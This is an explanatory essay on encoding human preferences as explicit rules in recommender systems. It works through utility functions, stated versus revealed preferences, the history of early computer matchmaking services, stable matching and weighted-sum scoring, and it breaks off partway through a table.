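# Writing human preferences as explicit rules for automated recommendation, and how such rules fail

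## Preferences, rules and recommendations

A recommender system is software that picks a few options likely to suit a particular person from a set too large for anyone to look through. Film sites, job boards, hotel booking pages and dating services all use them. Most large ones learn from behaviour, recording what people watched, bought or clicked and predicting what they will click next. An older kind asks people what they want and applies the answers as written rules. The first computer matchmakers, in the 1950s and 1960s, worked this way. A news feed in 2026 that lets its reader type "fewer celebrity stories" into a box works in a loosely similar way.

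Writing preferences as explicit rules assumes that people can say what they want and that a formula can express what they say. Both assumptions are true often enough to make written rules useful, but they also fail in ways that psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied for decades.

### Basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation. Under this definition, someone who likes tea has a preference only if they like it more than something else, such as coffee. Recommenders need this comparison because they have to rank options.

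An attribute is a recorded feature of an option, such as a hotel's price or whether it has a pool. The morning light in the rooms is also a feature, but it becomes an attribute only when somebody records it.

An explicit rule is a criterion written so that a machine can apply it and a person can read it. It may be a cut-off that excludes an option outright ("nothing over 150 euros a night"), a weight that sets how much one attribute counts relative to the others ("price matters twice as much as location"), or an order of priority ("a pool first, then Wi-Fi").

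A utility function is a formula that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. A flat-hunter who takes off a point for every 100 euros of rent and adds three for a balcony is using one. *Knowledge-based recommender systems* (Uta, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher shopping for survey software. A package gets 10 points for economy if its licence is free, and 10 points for quality for each of three features it includes. The program multiplies each total by the importance the buyer gives it and adds the results. If economy and quality each count for 0.5, a paid package with all three features scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15, and a free package with one feature scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If the buyer instead sets economy at 0.8 and quality at 0.2, the paid package scores 6 and the free one still scores 10, so the free package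 ranks first.

"Utility" here means a number built to reflect preferences, not an amount of pleasure. Economists once equated utility with pleasure and derived preferences from amounts of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, and economists came to treat preferences as basic instead. The preferences must therefore be consistent before any number can reflect them. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can represent those preferences. People can form such circular preferences when a different attribute decides each comparison.

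### The five steps of a rule-based recommender

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) built a small recommender of this kind for an experiment in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. It has a catalogue of 194 hotels, with a parallel version for instant coffee, and is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The designers first choose the attributes. They listed facilities such as a pool, a bar and a restaurant for hotels, and properties such as roast level and caffeine for coffee. Anything missing from the list cannot affect the recommendation. A guest who cares most about a quiet room cannot express that through a list of facilities, so the system may recommend a hotel located above a nightclub because its pool matches the guest's preferences.

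The next step is elicitation, or asking people what they prefer. Participants ticked the features they wanted and ranked them by importance. However, people will answer a question whether or not they have a settled answer to it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, reports that people are poor at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger view, held by some psychologists, that people construct an overall preference when somebody asks for it, so the form of the questionnaire partly shapes the answer.

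The third step is coding, which turns answers into numbers a program can use. In the hotel study, the top-ranked feature received a weight of 1.0, the next 0.8, the next 0.6, and so on down to a minimum of 0.2. Features that a participant had ticked but not ranked received 0.1. Participants chose the order of the features, but the designers set the gaps between the weights, following a convention of decision analysis. If two guests rank the pool first and Wi-Fi second, both get weights of 1.0 and 0.8, even if one is travelling only for the pool and the other barely prefers it to Wi-Fi.

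Then the program scores each hotel by adding up the weights of its features. For a participant who ranked pool, Wi-Fi and restaurant in that order, a hotel with a pool and Wi-Fi gets 1.8 and one with Wi-Fi and a restaurant gets 1.4, which seems right. But lesser features can together outweigh the most important one, so the hotel with Wi-Fi and a restaurant also beats a hotel with only a pool, which gets 1.0. Parents who have promised their children a pool would need a cut-off that excludes hotels without one. Cut-offs, however, can exclude every option. In the software example of Uta and colleagues, a buyer who insists on a free licence and on A/B testing (trying two versions of something on different people) gets an empty list, because none of the five packages offers both, and has to give up one demand to see any results.

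Last, the program returns its results, usually as a short list. A matchmaking program may instead return a pair, which has to suit both people in it. Halimeh and colleagues settled on four options after participants in a pilot found six overwhelming. In their experiment, all four options matched a participant's most important stated preferences equally well, and two of them also had an environmental credential, such as a hotel certificate or recyclable coffee packaging. Stating the credential plainly hardly changed people's choices. The share of people picking a greener option rose to 69% when the text emphasized the credential's benefits, and to 67% when it mentioned that other customers chose such products. With 529 participants across the two product types, this is decent evidence that the wording of a list can change choices even when the options fit the stated criteria equally well.

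### How learned recommenders differ

A learned recommender infers what to recommend from past behaviour or ratings, without written criteria for what makes an option good. Uta and colleagues describe the two classic forms. Collaborative filtering finds people whose tastes resemble the user's and recommends what they liked. Content-based filtering recommends things similar to what the user already chose, so someone who bought Depeche Mode's "Personal Jesus" might be offered Johnny Cash's version.

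The feed of the social network X is a large current example. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, on the company's January 2026 release of its code, describes a model that works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. In its description of the code, X says it removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the heuristics, or rules of thumb. It also says that a post's final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The written criteria for a good post have therefore largely gone, but the learned system still uses a formula whose weights determine how much a reply counts relative to a like.

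Designers still write rules partly because systems that learn preferences need past data. A new user has no history and a new product has no ratings, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Even an old history may be useless. Uta and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who returns after ten years with entirely different needs. A rule-based system can ask users what they want now. *A Study on Enhancing User Engagement by Employing Gamified Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that such systems need no large dataset and cope well with new items, but require expertise from the people who build them.

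There is also some evidence that asking people about their preferences reveals things that behavioural records miss. People rate the films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like, so a database of ratings is a biased sample of anyone's taste. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which makes this point, studied users of the film site MovieLens and found that they predicted their own ratings of particular films they had not yet seen better than recommender systems did. This supports asking people, but it less clearly supports asking them for rules, because someone could be good at predicting their rating of a particular film and bad at stating a general criterion such as "nothing over two hours".

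Written rules can also be inspected. Anyone can recompute the hotel's 1.8 by hand, and a regulator can read a rule that keeps high-risk investments away from clients who are unwilling to take risks. Article 27(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act, quoted in Reviglio and Fabbri (2024), requires online platforms to explain "in plain and intelligible language" the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have to change them. The operator of a rule-based system could largely comply by publishing its rules, while the operator of a learned system has to summarise a model whose internal criteria nobody wrote.

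The user can also correct a rule. In critiquing, the program shows an example and the user names what is wrong with it. In an example from Uta and colleagues, a software buyer starts with a free package that has basic statistics and asks for more statistical features. No free package has them, so the program offers the nearest match, which costs 100. The buyer then asks for multiple-choice questions as well, and accepts the third package shown. Each objection changes a requirement that the buyer can see. In a feed that learns only from engagement, the closest a user can come to this is clicking on different things for a while, without knowing whether the recommendations will improve.

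Asking people what they want has recently come back into favour because chatbots built on large language models let them state their needs in conversation. Halimeh and colleagues see this as a revival of the older, preference-based approach.

### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured both in the same young adults. Participants divided ten coins among types of content according to how much of each they wanted in their feed. They also had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Anyone who gave low-quality news one coin or none, and then engaged with it in the feed, counted as showing a gap between the two.

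Learned recommenders infer what people want from what they do, a habit inherited from economics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without any reference to mental states. Few economists fully adopted his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the habit of inferring wants from behaviour remained. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this is a mistake. They give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host, going by the guest's behaviour, refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

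There is stronger evidence from retirement savings plans. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) discusses four American companies that changed the default in their plans. Six months after joining, between 25% and 43% of new employees were enrolled when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. It is much more plausible that many employees never made a choice than that the new default changed what half the workforce wanted, so enrolment probably doesn't simply reveal employees' preferences.

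Even active choices can contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives half weight to everything after the present, and who can make an investment that takes 4 units of effort and gives a benefit of 6 one period later. Well in advance, the person discounts both the effort and the benefit, values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1, and plans to make it. When the day comes, the person no longer discounts the effort, values the investment at −4 + 3 = −1, and backs out. Both decisions are revealed preferences, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one to respect.

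Defining preferences by what people say they want works no better. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey told researchers that they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. They may have wanted to save and kept putting it off, or they may have given the answer that sounded responsible. Economists have traditionally dismissed such reports as cheap talk. Beshears and colleagues agree that self-reports cannot be taken at face value, but argue that people also act to make an impression, and that it would be odd to work out what somebody wants without considering their own view.

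People's statements and choices are both evidence of what Beshears and colleagues call normative preferences, those that represent a person's actual interests. Some philosophers describe something similar, the preferences a person would have after calm deliberation with all the relevant facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be. A designer therefore can't check a rule against normative preferences directly and has to rely on more statements and choices.

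### The connection with AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people want and value. Researchers in the field often try to condense a goal into a utility function, but McKinlay and colleagues find that such functions often fail to capture what people really desire. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, distinguishes between a system that fails to adopt its designers' specification and one that faithfully adopts a poor specification. A rule-based recommender is close to a pure case of faithful adoption. The hotel program calculates the sum its designers wrote, so if the list of attributes leaves out noise, or the coding overstates the pool, the error affects every guest. A faster computer would not correct this, and a system that pursues an incomplete criterion strongly can do more damage than one that pursues it weakly.

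## How the first computer matchmakers worked

A matchmaking program, unlike one that recommends hotels, has to suit both people, and matching a popular client with one person may leave another without a suitable match. The people who built the first matchmakers, between 1956 and the early 1970s, dealt with these problems using punched cards and very little computer time. Several of their questionnaires survive, so we can compare the questions they asked with how they used the answers.

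### The Univac couple

In 1956 Art Linkletter, host of the American television show *People Are Funny*, decided to find a husband and wife by computer. He asked Paul Popenoe of the American Institute of Family Relations in Los Angeles for help. That November, Time reported that Popenoe had drawn up a list of 32 items that affect a marriage, including race, religion, politics, weight, pets, drinking and a preference for double or twin beds. Linkletter advertised in local newspapers for people over 21 who wanted a mate, and sent a questionnaire on these items to the more than 4,000 who replied. A Univac, an early commercial computer, sorted the answers and matched John Caran, a 28-year-old advertising man, with Barbara Smith, a 23-year-old receptionist. They met for the first time on camera.

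The rule seems to have been to match people who gave similar answers. Radio Mirror (1957) printed a 28-item version of the questionnaire for readers to try on their own dates, and compared the couple's answers. Both wanted to marry, supported the same political party, and liked baseball, tennis, dancing, foreign travel and pets. He chose twin beds, while she chose a double. He also answered that he was going steady, which you would expect to rule him out as a potential husband. If the magazine reported the forms correctly, the matching process either counted that answer as one difference among many or ignored it.

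Most of the items asked people to describe themselves, including their hair color. Clients could not request a partner's hair color, and apart from objecting to smoking and drinking, they had almost no way to say what they wanted in a partner. Linkletter's staff made up for this by interviewing candidates. Caran remembered discussing his ideal girl with them months before they chose him, so the match probably did not depend on the computer alone.

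The couple got engaged within weeks, between their third and fourth appearances. By then they had dined out at the show's expense and played a word game for prizes of up to $5,000. They left the show after a fifth appearance with $2,000 and the promise of a honeymoon in Europe, but they had not married when Radio Mirror's March 1957 issue went to press. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 questions for the ideal pen pal*, writes that the show dropped the computer pairings in 1957 without a result, and that one Univac couple married in Hollywood in 1958, with the host as best man. He does not name them, so they may not have been Caran and Smith. Either way, this is poor evidence for Popenoe's 32 items, because according to Radio Mirror none of the other couples Univac introduced on the show had taken to each other.

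### Stanford's difference scores

Three years later, two Stanford students, Jim Harvey and Phil Fialer, needed a term project for a course on computing machines and wanted to throw a party. They wrote a questionnaire and a program to pair the guests. According to Stanford Magazine's *Punch-Card Love* (2007), the university allowed them five or ten minutes on its IBM 650, enough for ten couples. They picked a lock one evening to run the rest, and in the end paired 49 men with 49 women.

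History of Information's *Marriage Planning Service* reproduces an account of how one program matched couples. The program compared each man's answers with each woman's and gave every possible couple a difference score. One simple way to calculate such a score is to add up the gaps between answers. If he answers 2 and 5 on two five-point questions and she answers 3 and 1, their difference is 1 + 4 = 5. With 49 men and 49 women, there are 2,401 scores. The program matched the couple with the lowest score, removed them from the pool, and repeated this with those who remained until everyone had a partner.

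The couples paired first were well matched, but the last ones were made up of whoever was left. A 30-year-old single mother was paired with a freshman from the Stanford Marching Band. None of the 49 pairings lasted.

A party of four is enough to show what went wrong. Call the men m1 and m2 and the women w1 and w2, and suppose their difference scores are these:

| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| **m1** | 1 | 2 |
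| **m2** | 2 | 10 |

The program starts with the lowest score, so it pairs m1 with w1. That leaves m2 and w2, who have almost nothing in common, and the total difference is 1 + 10 = 11. Pairing m1 with w2 and m2 with w1 would have given 2 + 2 = 4. The program never tries this because it matches the best couple first and never undoes a match.

Harvey and Fialer knew that they were not finding the best overall fit, and blamed the shortage of computer time. They could not have tried every possible arrangement, since 49 men and 49 women can pair off in about 6 × 10⁶² ways. The mathematician Harold Kuhn had published a much faster way to find the lowest total in 1955, but even that would have been hard to run in a few minutes on an IBM 650.

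### Stable matching

The pairing with the better total, 4, could break up if everyone prefers a partner with a lower difference score. It matches m1 with w2 and m2 with w1, each at a difference of 2, but m1 and w1 differ by only 1. Both would rather be with each other, and if they leave their partners, m2 and w2 are left together and the total returns to 11.

Nobody can do this in the program's own pairing. m2 would much rather be with w1, but she prefers her partner, m1. w2 would rather be with m1, but he prefers w1. So m2 and w2 are badly matched, but neither can switch, because the person each wants has no reason to agree.

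In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley named this property stability. A matching is stable if no man and woman would both prefer each other to their partners. The Stanford method always produces a stable matching as long as no two scores are equal and the scores reflect what people want. The couple with the lowest score are each other's first choice, so neither would leave for someone else. Once they are removed, the same is true of the lowest-scoring couple among those who remain. Hasty programming was therefore not the only cause of what happened to the freshman and the single mother. A program that lowered the total difference could have spared them only by keeping apart other people who would have preferred each other.

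A single difference score rates a match as equally good for both people, which is often wrong. Gale and Shapley's method, deferred acceptance, avoids this by having each person rank everyone on the other side. Each man proposes to his first choice. Each woman provisionally keeps the best proposal she has received and rejects the others. The rejected men propose to their next choices, and a woman drops the man she has kept if one she ranks higher proposes. The process stops when no one is rejected. In the party of four, both men first propose to w1, who keeps m1. Then m2 proposes to w2, who has no other offer.

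The result is always stable. If a man prefers some woman to the partner he ends up with, he must have proposed to her earlier, and she must have turned him down for somebody she liked better. Women only change partners for someone they prefer, so she still has a partner she prefers to him and will not leave.

Which side proposes can affect who gets their first choice. Suppose Carl prefers Ann and Dan prefers Beth, but Ann prefers Dan and Beth prefers Carl. If the men propose, each gets his first choice at once and both women get their second. If the women propose, they get their first choices and the men get their second. Both outcomes are stable, so whoever writes the program decides which side to favour by choosing who proposes.

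The guarantee also depends on having two separate groups. Gale and Shapley showed that when anyone may pair with anyone, as with students sharing rooms, there may be no stable arrangement. Suppose A likes B best and then C, B likes C best and then A, C likes A best and then B, and all three put D last. Whoever is paired with D is the first choice of one of the other two, and those two students would rather share with each other than with their current roommates.

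The best-known use of the idea is in assigning new doctors to hospitals. Kai (2026) writes in *How Singapore's government-run dating service works* that American hospitals have used a similar system to fill their training posts since the 1950s, before the algorithm had its name. Doctors and hospitals interview each other and submit ranked lists, which the algorithm turns into a stable match. Stability matters in practice because a doctor and a hospital who preferred each other to their assigned partners would have a reason to make a private deal and ignore the scheme. The doctors and hospitals have met before they rank each other, whereas a computer matchmaker has to work out from a form how two strangers would rank each other.

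### What the commercial services asked

Joan Ball, who ran a marriage bureau in London, owned the first business in Britain or the United States to match people by computer. Hicks (2016), in *Computer Love*, a history of these services, dates the first run of her St. James Computer Dating Service to 1964. The following year she merged it with another bureau run by a woman to form Com-Pat. Many of its clients were older than the students who used the American services, and some were divorced or widowed.

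Com-Pat concentrated on what its clients would not tolerate in a partner, which the previous section called cut-offs. This is sensible when people are looking for a spouse, since one intolerable trait can ruin a marriage however good the rest is. But each added cut-off can exclude more candidates, and in matchmaking both people's cut-offs apply. Com-Pat began with about 2,500 clients. Suppose that half were men, and that each client named ten traits, each of which independently excluded a fifth of the other sex. A woman would then find about 134 of the 1,250 men acceptable, and only about 14 of those would accept her. A bureau working this way needs many clients, and getting more was one reason for Ball's merger.

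Operation Match, which started at Harvard in 1965, combined cut-offs with weights. Its founders did not have Ball's experience of arranging marriages. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Operation Match* (2018), Jeffrey Tarr and his fellow students based the questions on their own dating criteria. They included one about the ideal date's bra size but later dropped it.

*Operation Match* (1965), a form that Compatibility Research, Inc. sold for three dollars, opens with "absolute factors" (race, religion, college, height and age), which a candidate had to satisfy before the computer would consider anything else. The next sections ask about interests, attitudes and reactions to awkward situations, such as an "embarrassingly unattractive" blind date. After each of these subjects, the client rated how important it was for a date to be similar, on a four-point scale from unimportant to very important.

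These importance ratings let clients set their own weights, but only coarsely. A single rating covered all 34 interests, from folk music to agriculture. A student who only wanted someone to ski with had to give bridge and the German language the same weight as skiing.

The last part of the form had 30 questions that each client answered twice, once as "myself" and once as "my ideal date". A humanities student could ask to meet a social scientist, and anyone who did not care could write a zero to make the program skip the question. The double answers fixed the main defect of the Univac questionnaire, which gave clients little room to ask for someone different from themselves. The 1966 edition of Compatibility Research, Inc.'s *Operation Match* advertised them as a guarantee that "you, not the computer, do the choosing".

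That was only partly true. For interests and attitudes towards sex, a client could ask for similarity or say the subject was unimportant, but could not ask for a difference. The form also let men set only a minimum height and age for a woman, and women only a maximum height and age for a man. So a woman could name an ideal height but could not rule out men shorter than herself, and a man could not set an upper age limit. The founders presumably assumed that the man would be taller and older.

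Dateline, which John Patterson founded in London in 1967 after seeing a Harvard service at work, used the simplest coding. Hicks quotes a London Times description of clients entering a 1 or a 0 for nearly 100 questions. A computer can compare such answers quickly, but a 1 or a 0 can't distinguish someone who goes to church at Christmas from someone who goes every morning. Operation Match's five-point scales recorded some of these differences in degree.

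Patterson would not explain how he paired people at Dateline, so it is unclear how much the coding mattered. Some women received no matches, and others were matched with men who bore no relation to their answers. Patterson joked that even members with nothing else in common "have at least all joined Dateline". Dateline became the largest computer dating firm in Britain and bought Com-Pat in 1974.

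### Questions that the program ignored

At a February 2026 event, Tarr said that Operation Match's computer sort effectively used only 10 of the form's 150 questions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dating in a Digital World* (2026). That total matches the Crimson's description of 75 questions about the client and the same 75 about the date. The surviving 1965 form, which was already the third version of the test, has 75 questions to answer once and 30 to answer twice. Tarr may have been thinking of an earlier version, and he was speaking six decades later, but he had no obvious reason to make his own program sound cruder than it was.

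If he is right, most of what clients wrote made no difference. Someone who thought hard about whether to put a zero beside "conformist" was probably adjusting a number that the program never read. An advantage of written rules is that people can inspect them, but Operation Match's clients could inspect only the questionnaire, whose length was a misleading guide to the rule on the punched cards.

Ten questions may have been about the most that would still leave enough candidates. If each of ten criteria excludes half of the remaining candidates, only about one in a thousand is left, which is only a few people in a college area with several thousand students. Weighting the answers would not have reduced the pool in this way, but it requires more computation, and Tarr and his partner were renting an IBM 1401 in the cheap off-hours.

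Some clients were still pleased. The 1966 booklet quotes a woman who found her match "uncanny" and another who hoped to marry hers the following June, and the museum mentions couples who still thank Tarr. But a service that introduces well over 100,000 students to one another will produce some happy couples however it pairs them. Testing whether the questions helped would have required comparing the matches with random pairs. Psychologists who held a "computer dance" at the University of Minnesota in the 1960s did pair students at random, apart from a rule about height, but they had no computed matches for comparison.

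### The brother and the sister

Lewis Altfest, an accountant, and Robert Ross, a programmer at IBM, set up the New York service TACT (Technical Automated Compatibility Testing) in 1965. Altfest got the idea from a machine at the New York World's Fair that found people pen pals. Clients answered a survey of 100 questions, according to Gizmodo's *eDating in the 1960s Was No Joke*, and paid five dollars for five names.

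MeTV's *Forget dating apps, the Sixties had "computer matchmaking"* recounts that a 1960s computer matchmaking program once matched a brother with his sister. The two probably scored well as a match. Siblings usually share a religion, a race, a class background and often a city, so a program that looks for similar people will tend to rank them near the top. Presumably nobody wrote a rule to exclude siblings because a human matchmaker would never need one.

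A rule against pairing siblings is harder to add afterwards than it sounds. A program that never pairs people with the same surname will keep apart many unrelated people named Smith, and it will miss a sister who kept her married name after a divorce. The reliable way is to ask every client for their siblings' names, so someone has to anticipate the problem before printing the form.

An extra rule can also exclude a good match. Ross told the BBC that TACT had paired a man and woman who had recently broken off their engagement to each other. They took the match as fate and got married. A careful designer might well have added a rule against pairing former partners, which would have prevented this match.

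### Whose rules were they?

Hicks argues that these services presented themselves as modern and scientific while reproducing the social order of the time. Their owners decided which questions mattered, and the services mostly matched people of the same class, race and religion. Ball told the Times that the computer could spare clients the embarrassment of meeting people with "the wrong background and nationality and politics and religion". Hicks reads "background" as a euphemism for class and race. On this view, conservatism was part of what the services sold, because it made a slightly disreputable business look safe.

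The matchmakers did some of the sorting before anyone filled in a form, by choosing whom to recruit. Operation Match recruited at colleges. Altfest and Ross talked their way past doormen on the wealthy east side of Manhattan and copied names from the mailboxes. Hicks thinks choosing similar clients mattered more than the questionnaires or the programs, and Tarr's remark about the ten questions fits that view well.

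One defence of the services is that they gave people what they asked for. Hicks largely accepts this, remarking that most early users hoped, consciously or not, for someone just like themselves. Operation Match let clients tick one, two or all three racial groups, accept any religion, and put a zero beside social class. Some clients complained when a service was not strict enough. In 1983 a woman wrote to the Times to warn others about Dateline, which had matched her with men of Asian descent after she had asked for white Europeans only.

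This defence covers only the choices that the forms let clients make. Operation Match searched only "the opposite sex", so a gay student had no way to ask for a match of the same sex. Borchers explains that people did not think it proper for a woman to make the first call, so TACT printed telephone numbers only on the cards it sent to men, without asking the women whether they agreed.

The way a question is presented can also influence the answer. On the 1965 form, race comes straight after sex, in a section for requirements that a date must meet. A student who had never considered race a requirement would learn from the layout that other people did. TACT gave clients a list of possible dislikes that included foreigners, homosexuals and interracial marriage. Ticks on such a list reflect both what clients already felt and what the list suggested to them, and nobody can now separate the two.

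The ticks create a further problem even if every one was sincere. In a hypothetical pool of 90 white men and 10 Black men, 80% of the white men tick "Caucasian only" and everyone else accepts anybody. A white woman can meet all 100 men, but a Black woman can meet only 28, the 18 white men who did not exclude her and the 10 Black men. At a party, some of the other 72 might have talked to her and changed their minds, but the program prevents them from meeting. "The clients wanted it" is therefore an incomplete answer, because the program follows the men's wishes exactly by overriding those of another client.

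Hicks relies mainly on newspaper reports, advertisements and the founders' statements rather than records of who met whom, so the size of these effects is unknown. The material supports the claim that the designers built in assumptions about sex and respectability that clients could not change. Responsibility for bias by race and religion looks shared, because clients supplied much of the prejudice and the services made it quick to act on.

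Outsiders also had some influence over the questions. Peter Small ran a small service near London that asked clients about bondage and domination. A court forced him to close it in 1967 after a 14-year-old got hold of the form. The risk of closure gave matchmakers good reason to keep their questionnaires conventional, whatever their clients wanted.

### FirstDate, 2026

In September 2026 GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, launched FirstDate, a matchmaking pilot for public officers aged 21 to 35. It combines a 1960s-style questionnaire with Gale and Shapley's algorithm. The officers behind it wondered whether people find a partner more easily when they consider fewer candidates. Ang (2026) reports in *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers* that each participant receives one match per cycle, with compatibility scores, and that a match goes ahead only if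 both people agree.

Kai has published the 33-item questionnaire. Some items would have fit on an Operation Match form, such as those on smoking, religion and the youngest and oldest acceptable age, though everyone can now set both age limits. Others cover screen time, travel, the state of one's bedroom and what one does during an argument. No question covers race, class, income, height or looks, all of which Operation Match asked about. An optional item for "hard nos", such as smoking, different dietary needs and a different religion, serves the same purpose as Com-Pat's list of things that clients would not tolerate.

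An attribute can still affect matches when the questionnaire doesn't ask about it. In Singapore, religion and diet often follow ethnic lines, and most Malays are Muslim and eat halal food. A rule that excludes people of another religion or diet can therefore stand in for ethnicity, whether or not the user intends it to. Such a rule is less crude than a box marked "Caucasian only", and people can have good reasons for wanting a partner who shares their faith or diet, but it may partly have the same effect on who meets whom.

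Ang (2026) reports in *Govt staff dating pilot* that GovTech set a rule that FirstDate will not match colleagues from the same agency. A compatibility questionnaire would easily miss this exclusion because colleagues, like siblings, have a lot in common and would often score well.

The step between the answers and the algorithm is less certain. Deferred acceptance needs each participant to rank candidates, and FirstDate's participants don't rank anybody. Alvin Roth, who shared a Nobel prize with Shapley for work on matching, notes in *First Date* (2026) that the system infers their preferences from the questionnaire. He gives this only a sentence, but the matches depend heavily on it. Most of the 33 items ask what people are like, and only a handful ask about the partner. If a woman answers that she is still up at two in the morning, the software has to assume either that she wants another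 night owl or that she doesn't mind. Operation Match would have asked about her own habits and then about the partner she wanted. FirstDate does ask whether a match should have the same social energy or whether opposites attract, but it doesn't ask this kind of question about sleep, tidiness or money.

The algorithm guarantees stability only for the rankings it receives. If the software ranks night owls first for someone who would be happier with an early riser, the match will still be stable in Gale and Shapley's sense, but two participants who would really prefer each other may never learn of each other.

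## Turning answers into a ranking

Suppose someone looking for a flat has visited three and scored each out of 10 for price, location and quiet, where 10 for price means very cheap.

| Flat | Price | Location | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| **B** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Adding up the scores puts A first, with 20 points against 19 for C and 18 for B. If the flat-hunter insists on at least 5 for everything, A fails on quiet and C fails on location, which leaves B. If price comes before everything else, C wins because it is the cheapest. The same scores produce three different recommendations, depending on the formula. The designer of a recommender usually chooses the formula, and the user rarely sees it.

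Each formula suits only people who would accept certain trade-offs and refuse others, so a designer has to know which trade-offs it assumes they will accept before applying it to their answers.

### Distance from an ideal

One simple rule is to ask people to describe their ideal and recommend whatever comes closest. Operation Match's questions about "my ideal date" suit this rule. Stanford's difference score also measured distance, but between two people's answers.

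If the ideal flat scores 10 on everything, we can measure a flat's distance from it by adding up the gaps between their scores. A is 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 points away, C is 0 + 6 + 5 = 11 and B is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. This always gives the same order as the plain sum, because a flat's distance is 30 minus its total score.

The straight-line distance from geometry gives a different answer. It squares each gap, adds the squares and takes the square root:

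distance = √(gap₁² + gap₂² + gap₃²)

Now B is closest at √48 ≈ 6.9, followed by C at √61 ≈ 7.8 and A at √66 ≈ 8.1. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones, and the noise gap accounts for 64 of A's total of 66 before taking the root. So a designer who chooses "closest to the ideal" still has to decide how much a single serious flaw should matter.

Uta and colleagues list four ways to score an attribute. Less is better for a price, and more is better for a camera's resolution. An exact match is best for a car's colour, and nearer is better for the size of a television that has to suit a living room. Choosing the wrong method can produce silly results. If a form asks for an ideal rent and a flat-hunter enters 900 euros, a nearer-is-better rule will rank a flat at 900 above an identical one at 700.

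### What a weighted sum assumes

The most common formula is the weighted sum, the same kind of rule that scored the survey software:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are a flat's scores, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1, and V is the flat's overall value. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British public-sector decisions, treats this formula as the standard way to compare options that are good in different respects.

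Any of the three flats can win under this formula. Give quiet a weight of q and split the rest equally between price and location. A then scores 9 − 7q, C scores 7 − 2q, and B always scores 6. A comes first if q is below 0.4, C if q is between 0.4 and 0.5, and B if q is above 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on where the weights come from, which the next section covers. But the formula also rests on assumptions that can be false whatever the weights are.

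It assumes that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on any other. In flat A, a low rent and a good location make up for the noise, but they would not for a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day. She could raise the weight on quiet until A drops out, but quiet would then also dominate her choice between a flat that scores 7 for quiet and one that scores 9, even though she could sleep well in either. Like the parents who had promised their children a pool, she needs a cut-off, with ordinary weights above it. The civil service guide similarly suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and removing the options that fall below it before scoring the rest.

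A weighted sum also has trouble with compromises. Suppose one flat scores 10 for price and 1 for quiet, another scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 5 and 5. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided flats gets at least 5.5, so the balanced flat never comes first, although plenty of people would choose it. Multiplying the scores favours the balanced flat, which gets 25 while the others get 10 each. For the original three flats, multiplication gives B 216, C 200 and A 162.

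Another assumption is that each attribute contributes independently of the others. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, imagines a house buyer for whom this is false. If two houses are cheap, the buyer prefers the larger one because they can afford to hold parties in the extra space. If both are expensive, the buyer prefers the smaller one because they would have no money left for parties, and extra space would just mean more cleaning. Adding separate scores for price and space can't reproduce these preferences, because extra space would have to add points in one case and subtract them in the other.

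Morton's other example, which has more serious consequences, is the quality-adjusted life year. Health economists use it to measure the benefit of a treatment, multiplying the length of life gained by a number for its quality. If they added the two instead, a treatment that didn't extend life would still score points for excellent health during the extra time, even though there was none.

According to the civil service guide, analysts can recognise this problem when people hesitate to state a preference and say "it depends". An analyst in the room can then ask what it depends on and redesign the criteria, but an online form with a slider for "space" will record a number even if the person's preference depends on something else.

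The formula also needs comparable scales. After weighting, a point for price must be worth as much as a point for quiet, and on each scale the step from 2 to 3 must be worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. Raw measurements rarely meet these conditions. In the guide's example of a crisis response service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

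One shortcut is to give the worst option on the list 0 and the best 100 for each attribute, and to place the rest in proportion between them. The guide calls this a local scale, meaning one whose limits come from the options themselves. It is convenient, but each flat's score then depends on which other flats are on the market. Suppose somebody lists a fourth flat, D, which is extremely expensive and scores 0 for price, 5 for location and 5 for quiet.

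| Flat | Price + location + quiet, without D | Price + location + quiet, with D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 75 + 100 + 0 = 175 | 90 + 100 + 0 = 190 |
| **B** | 0 + 40 + 100 = 140 | 60 + 40 + 100 = 200 |
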